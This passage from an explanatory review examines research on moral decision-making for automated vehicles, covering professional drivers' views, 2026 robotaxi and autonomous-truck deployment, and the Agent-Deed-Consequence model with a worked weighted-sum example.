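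Even with full saturation, the researchers would have heard most of the opinions that drivers hold but wouldn't know how common each one is. If 30% of truck drivers disliked their work, the probability that four chosen at random would all like it would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so all four interviewees could be satisfied even if many drivers are not. These four were volunteers, which makes it even harder to generalise from them.

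Counts of how often a topic came up have a similar weakness, since one talkative driver can raise the total for a whole group. The interviews are more useful for finding concerns that engineers and officials might otherwise miss, such as what happens when one passenger threatens another in a driverless car.

### Other studies of professional drivers

A larger American study, *Concerns, career decisions, and role changes* (Van Fossen, Schuster and colleagues, 2023), found many of the same concerns. The researchers spoke to 18 truck drivers, 8 supervisors and 25 managers in 2020 and 2021, mostly in small online groups. The drivers feared losing their jobs and losing control of the truck, but they doubted that AVs would ever replace them entirely, because somebody would have to deal with city streets, loading docks and emergencies. Like the drivers in the NC State study, they stressed the value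 of experience in bad weather or after a blown tyre.

Van Fossen and colleagues also found that some older drivers who had initially resisted electronic logging devices and adaptive cruise control came to accept them with use, although managers and younger drivers expected older drivers to reject automation and leave. Drivers' opinions of a technology before they use it may therefore not be a reliable guide to what they will think of it later.

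British drivers with experience of partial automation were much less positive about their work. Morton and colleagues interviewed eight at a truck stop and gathered comments from 25 people on a truckers' internet forum. They report that the job had become "boring, deskilled, undervalued and unappreciated", and that drivers expected driverless technology to make it worse. The drivers mostly blamed the industry. They said customers refused to let them use the toilet and employers used tracking systems to push them to work faster. But they liked the comfort of modern trucks, and some missed the days when they planned their own journeys. So they shared the NC State drivers' attachment to driving.

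Drivers in the British study told Morton and colleagues that they routinely mount pavements or leave their lane because a large truck can't otherwise get through, and that they use hazard lights or hand signals to negotiate with other road users. They wondered whether a driverless truck could ever bend the rules like this. Breaking a traffic rule always counts as the bad deed in the experiments by Dubljević's group, but for these drivers it was sometimes the only practical way to do the job.

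*It's not just a matter of getting technology into buses* (Silva and Cunha, 2026) used a method that could help researchers learn more about such decisions. Silva and Cunha held three group sessions with ten Portuguese bus drivers. The first two covered the drivers' current work and its difficulties, and in the third the drivers watched a video of an automated bus. They concluded that successful automation would depend on working conditions, schedules and street design as well as the technology. Starting with the details of the work makes it easier to see which skills an automated vehicle would have to replace.

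### The ten-year forecast and driverless services in 2026

Almost all the drivers in the NC State study thought widespread automation was at least ten years away (2030 or later). The ride-hailing drivers expected it in about ten years, and the truck drivers in ten to twenty.

Driverless taxis have developed faster than that. In September 2026, Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo's service was available in 14 cities. In California alone, Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides that month, or 357,000 a week, according to state data that Hubbard (2026) analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Remote staff still had to help the cars about four times per hundred rides between July and September. The business is also not financially secure. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued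 it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the same three months, on revenue of $372 million.

Some of the drivers' safety worries have proved reasonable. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) describes Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, and others that entered closed construction zones on freeways. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and the child reportedly had minor injuries.

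Defant argues that AVs should be compared with human drivers, and cites 39,254 traffic deaths in the United States in 2024. The drivers in the interviews mostly described what might go wrong with AVs, without asking how often people make comparable mistakes. But deaths are too rare for a quick comparison. At the national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about 0.4 deaths over the 33.3 million miles Waymo drove in California from July to September.

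Trucks are much further behind, contrary to Anthony's expectation that highways would come first. By June 2026, the trucks of Aurora, one of the leading companies, had driven 440,000 miles autonomously, according to Paxton (2026) in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. Seven human truckers driving 100,000 km each would cover that distance in a year. Production is growing, with a target rate of 1,000 new trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Another company, Kodiak, had not yet begun its driverless long-haul service in September but planned to by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

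Truck drivers have also begun to contest the rules on autonomous trucks through their union. In *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, Popa (2026) reports that the Teamsters sued to overturn California's rules days before Aurora and Kodiak received, in August 2026, the state's first permits to test these trucks.

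## How the findings are meant to guide automated vehicles

Dubljević proposed building the Agent-Deed-Consequence model into automated vehicles several years before his group published any experiments on traffic. In *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), he objects to the two designs that dominated the debate at the time: a "selfish" vehicle, which protects its passengers and itself above all else, and a utilitarian one, which minimises deaths. Neither takes other people's intentions into account. His main example is a terrorist attack like the one in Nice in 2016, in which a truck driver killed 86 people. If five attackers in a truck drive at an automated vehicle that can escape only by hitting a pedestrian, a utilitarian vehicle will count five lives against one and hit the pedestrian, and attackers who knew this could exploit it.

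Dubljević concedes that a more complex utilitarian program might do better, for example by counting the people the truck would go on to kill. The truck example is therefore a good reason for AVs to take malice into account, but a weaker reason to choose the Agent-Deed-Consequence model in particular.

The later papers are mostly about ordinary traffic. Together, they suggest that researchers should collect judgments about driving from several groups, estimate how much the agent, the deed and the consequence each count in those judgments, express these components as numbers, and build the result into the vehicle's planning software.

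### From ratings to software

In 2026, Cecchini and colleagues favoured combining ordinary people's intuitions with the judgment of experts, meaning ethicists and policymakers as well as people with practical knowledge, such as engineers and drivers. In 2023, Cecchini and colleagues gave a practical reason for including the public: if a small group of experts chose the principles, consumers who disliked them might refuse to use AVs, and the expected benefits, such as fewer crashes, would be lost.

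They don't explain what to do when the groups disagree, as the philosophers and ethicists who read the stories did about rule-breaking. Drivers have so far given interviews but no ratings. Dubljević is optimistic about disagreement because people with different moral theories often agree in practice. He points to the German ethics code for automated driving, whose drafters argued a good deal but agreed on most practical questions. He also notes that vehicles cross borders even though countries disagree about which side of the road to drive on. This comparison is less convincing, since either side is fine as long as everyone nearby uses the same one.

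As a next step, Pflanzer and colleagues propose giving each component a value from 0 to 1 and a weight for its importance. The results would become "ethical settings" in the planning layer of the vehicle's software. The perceptual layer interprets the sensor data, the planning layer chooses what to do, and another layer guides the movement. Dubljević prefers to combine programmed rules with machine learning, because rules learned entirely from data are hard to inspect.

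In *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, Cecchini and Dubljević (2025) adapt the model's three components to automated vehicles. Driving style replaces character, compliance with traffic rules remains the deed, and the distribution of risk replaces the outcome. They suggest separate ethical settings for each component.

### An example: speeding with an injured passenger

Pflanzer and colleagues mention a car that exceeds the speed limit to get an injured person to hospital, but they don't calculate what an AV should do. One simple method is a weighted sum, which Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, describe for a rival framework called Augmented Utilitarianism. Applied to the ADC model, it would be:

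Score = (weight of A × A) + (weight of D × D) + (weight of C × C)

The vehicle would choose the option with the higher score. All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration. C stands for the expected outcome. Speeding has the higher C score on the assumption that earlier treatment is worth a slightly greater risk of a crash. The weights for A, D and C are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in the "rules first" column, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the "outcomes first" column.

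| Option | A | D | C | Score, rules first | Score, outcomes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the limit | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Exceed the limit | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

With these values, the vehicle speeds whenever the weight of the outcome is more than 1.2 times the weight of the rule. The weight of character makes no difference, because the purpose of the trip is equally good at either speed. Character would matter if onlookers saw speeding as aggressive. Lowering A to 0.6 for the faster option reduces its "outcomes first" score from 0.80 to 0.71, which is still just above the slower option's score.

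If engineers replace the invented weights with the effects from the experiments, the result depends on whose judgments they use. With the philosophers' ratings from 2025, keeping to the limit scores about 1.1 points higher than speeding on the 10-point scale. With the ratings of the ethicists who read almost the same stories, speeding scores about 1.8 points higher, partly because they preferred drivers who broke the rule. Pflanzer and colleagues tentatively suggested that, if others replicated their findings, it might be more important for people and machines to follow rules than to break them to avoid minor harm, but the ethicists' ratings of the written stories support the opposite view.

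A weighted sum also treats the components as independent, but among the philosophers, breaking the rule lowered moral ratings of good drivers more than those of bad drivers. A vehicle that copied this pattern would be least likely to speed for people with the best intentions.

The value of 0.4 for speeding is also a guess, and the experiments can't help improve it. The drivers in the scenarios either kept a rule or broke it, so the ratings can't show how much worse it is to drive 20 miles per hour over the limit than five. Gros and colleagues similarly criticize the ADC model for often not being detailed enough to specify what should count within each component.

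An injured passenger may also raise the stakes, and weights from low-stakes stories might then not apply. Gros and colleagues asked 100 people how relevant various considerations were in different traffic scenarios. Their answers about physical harm, psychological harm, the legality of the AV's action and damage to the vehicle differed between life-and-death and everyday situations. An AV might therefore need several sets of weights and a reliable way to choose between them.

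### Character in AVs and in other drivers

The group sees two uses for its findings about character. One is to shape how an AV itself drives. People may see a vehicle as aggressive if it brakes hard or as kind if it lets others go first, even though it has no virtues. In 2026, Cecchini and colleagues suggested that developers could build signs of good character into acceleration, braking and courtesy at intersections, but they want to confirm the finding in first-person experiments before recommending that developers do so. The 2023 paper cites a preliminary simulator study in which people's trust in a self-driving car varied with how aggressively or prudently it drove. That study is more relevant to AV design than the group's own stories of kindness or cruelty to a child or a dog.

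The other use is to help AVs interpret the behaviour of human drivers. An AV might need to keep away from a distracted driver but block a malicious one. Cecchini and colleagues list four possible sources of information:

- **Vehicle type:** other vehicles could transmit this electronically. An ambulance suggests good intentions, and a car reported stolen suggests bad ones.
- **Incident history:** a driver's record could indicate recklessness.
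- **Ethical settings:** if owners can choose between, say, altruistic and egoistic settings, AVs could tell one another which they use.
- **Driving style:** weaving through traffic could indicate negligence, and steady driving could indicate care.

Dubljević had earlier suggested adapting a military system that identifies friends and enemies by radio transponder. Vehicles would count as "friend" if their drivers appear to obey the law, "neutral" or "unknown" if they break it harmlessly, and "enemy" if they cause considerable harm, for example in a hit-and-run. In a terrorist attack, empty AVs could then form a roadblock, and AVs with passengers would stop counting the attackers' lives when choosing whom to protect.

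Dubljević also describes an everyday case in which a truck breaks down on a country road where overtaking is illegal. Its transponder could send a "malfunctioning" signal, and AVs could then cross the line to pass it when it is safe. He thinks utilitarian AVs would wait behind the truck indefinitely because no lives are at risk. But a utilitarian program could also count the delay as a harm, and an AV can detect a breakdown without evaluating anyone's character.

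Collecting information about drivers raises a privacy problem. Cecchini and colleagues reply that they want AVs to judge people only as road users, and that driving style is the least intrusive information to collect because everyone can see it. They say they are describing possible sources of information without endorsing any policy, which leaves open whether a private company's car should be able to look up a stranger's accident record.

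AVs could also misinterpret another driver's behavior. Someone weaving through traffic and honking may be rushing to an emergency department. Cecchini and colleagues therefore treat driving style as limited evidence that other information can override. They suggest that a car could transmit a distress signal, much as drivers use hazard lights now, but acknowledge that people might abuse the signal and that it would face regulatory hurdles. An AV could instead interpret flashing lights, but they consider this less feasible and more prone to error.

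How much harm a mistake does depends on how the vehicle responds. Leaving extra space for a careful driver does little harm, but treating someone as an "enemy" could be disastrous. For example, if attackers hijacked a bus, automated vehicles that gave no weight to the lives on board would also stop protecting the hostages.

### From judging people to programming vehicles

Pflanzer and colleagues list the use of human drivers as one of the main limitations of their study and call for research on whether people judge AVs the same way. When an AV speeds to hospital, the "agent" could be the passenger who wants to get there, the owner who chose the settings or the company that wrote the software. People might forgive a frightened parent for speeding but not a company that programmed its whole fleet to do so.

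Participants also judged others without having to drive themselves. Observers tend to blame a stranger's accident too much on the person and too little on the circumstances, a bias called the fundamental attribution error. Pflanzer and colleagues reply that outsiders' judgments are what matter here, because other road users, the public and regulators will judge AVs from outside. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict whether people will accept a vehicle's behaviour, but the bias is a problem for teaching the vehicle how to drive, because observers may demand things that were impossible in the circumstances.

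The group proposes two kinds of experiment to address this. In the first, participants would make decisions in a driving simulator, and researchers would check whether their choices fit the model. In the second, participants would ride as passengers in AVs with ADC-based settings and report their moral judgments and their trust in the technology. The second would be especially useful because participants would be judging a machine, although somebody would first have to program its settings.

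Moral luck poses a further difficulty. If two drivers take the same risk and only one crashes, people often judge that driver more harshly. They may also decide that he was more careless, in which case the outcome affects their rating of the agent as well. An AV has to choose before the outcome is known, so Pflanzer and colleagues conclude that participants should judge decisions by their expected consequences. Cecchini and Dubljević's move from outcomes to the distribution of risk fits this conclusion, but the 2026 experiments still showed participants how each trip ended.

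Engineers can't simply multiply the existing ratings by the probability of a crash. Among the philosophers, a safe arrival raised the rating by 1.08 points, so by this method a manoeuvre that raised the chance of a minor collision by one percentage point would lower the rating by about 0.01 points. Breaking the rule would lower it by 2.73, so the vehicle would almost never break a rule to avoid a minor collision. People probably object to risky driving much more strongly than this calculation implies, but none of the traffic experiments has measured how people rate a risk.

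### What people accept and what is right

Even perfect data on what people find acceptable would not settle how a vehicle ought to behave. Philosophers call this the is-ought problem, and Dubljević responds to it in his 2020 paper. He agrees that the problem is a useful warning against hasty conclusions, such as inferring that women should be paid less than men because they are. But he argues that facts about people still matter in ethics because "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Since the model describes how people actually judge and includes the intuitions behind three major moral theories, he thinks it is reasonable to presume that it is sound unless critics show otherwise.

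The principle that "ought implies can" rules out impossible demands, but it doesn't help choose between actions a vehicle can take. An automated vehicle can easily keep to the speed limit. If most people accept driving five miles per hour over it, they may be right, or they may be underestimating the danger to pedestrians.

Cecchini and colleagues don't treat popular opinion as decisive either. They don't think biased judgments, such as those they suspect the Moral Machine of collecting, should inform AVs. This is sensible, but someone then has to decide which judgments to exclude, on grounds other than the ratings themselves. They also argue that consumers will reject AVs whose principles they dislike. That is a good reason to find out what people accept, but it concerns trust and sales, and a popular policy can still be unfair to people outside the car.

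### Claims about training AI

The group's press statements have sometimes been bolder than its papers. Before the group published any of the traffic experiments, Autonomous Vehicle International quoted Cecchini as saying the ratings could be used to develop algorithms for moral decisions in AVs. Dubljević expected thousands of participants, but the three experiments published since then analysed answers from 877 people.

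In NC State's 2025 press release, Dubljević called the philosophers' results generalisable and said the technique had "tremendous potential for AI training". But he said the next step was to find out how far the approach could be generalised. In the paper, Pflanzer and colleagues call the experiment a "proof of principle" and a precursor to programming automated vehicles.

Dubljević had been more cautious in NC State's *What Ethical Models for Autonomous Vehicles Don't Address* (2020). He said that researchers needed to confirm the earlier findings with more immediate media, such as virtual reality, and that "ethical" AVs needed vigorous testing in driving simulations before they regularly shared the road with people. The group has since run studies using video and a 360-degree screen, but has not published the driving simulations.

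The ADC model does not appear to have run in any vehicle or vehicle simulation so far. In September 2026, Cecchini and colleagues still described turning it into a guide for automated vehicle (AV) algorithms as a task for future research. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) include the model among ethical frameworks for AVs and say that these frameworks have mostly remained conceptual.

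Using their own framework, Gros and colleagues asked each of 89 Dutch university students to make 24 choices between two AV actions and a status quo option. The options differed on six considerations, including physical harm, legality and who was responsible for the danger. The researchers estimated a weight for each consideration, and a formula using these weights predicted 63.8% of choices. Random guessing would get a third right, or about half if the students rarely chose the status quo. The formula has not controlled a car either, and Gros and colleagues say that researchers must check it against real behaviour or realistic simulations. But it is based on choices about what an AV should do, which no ADC experiment has yet included.
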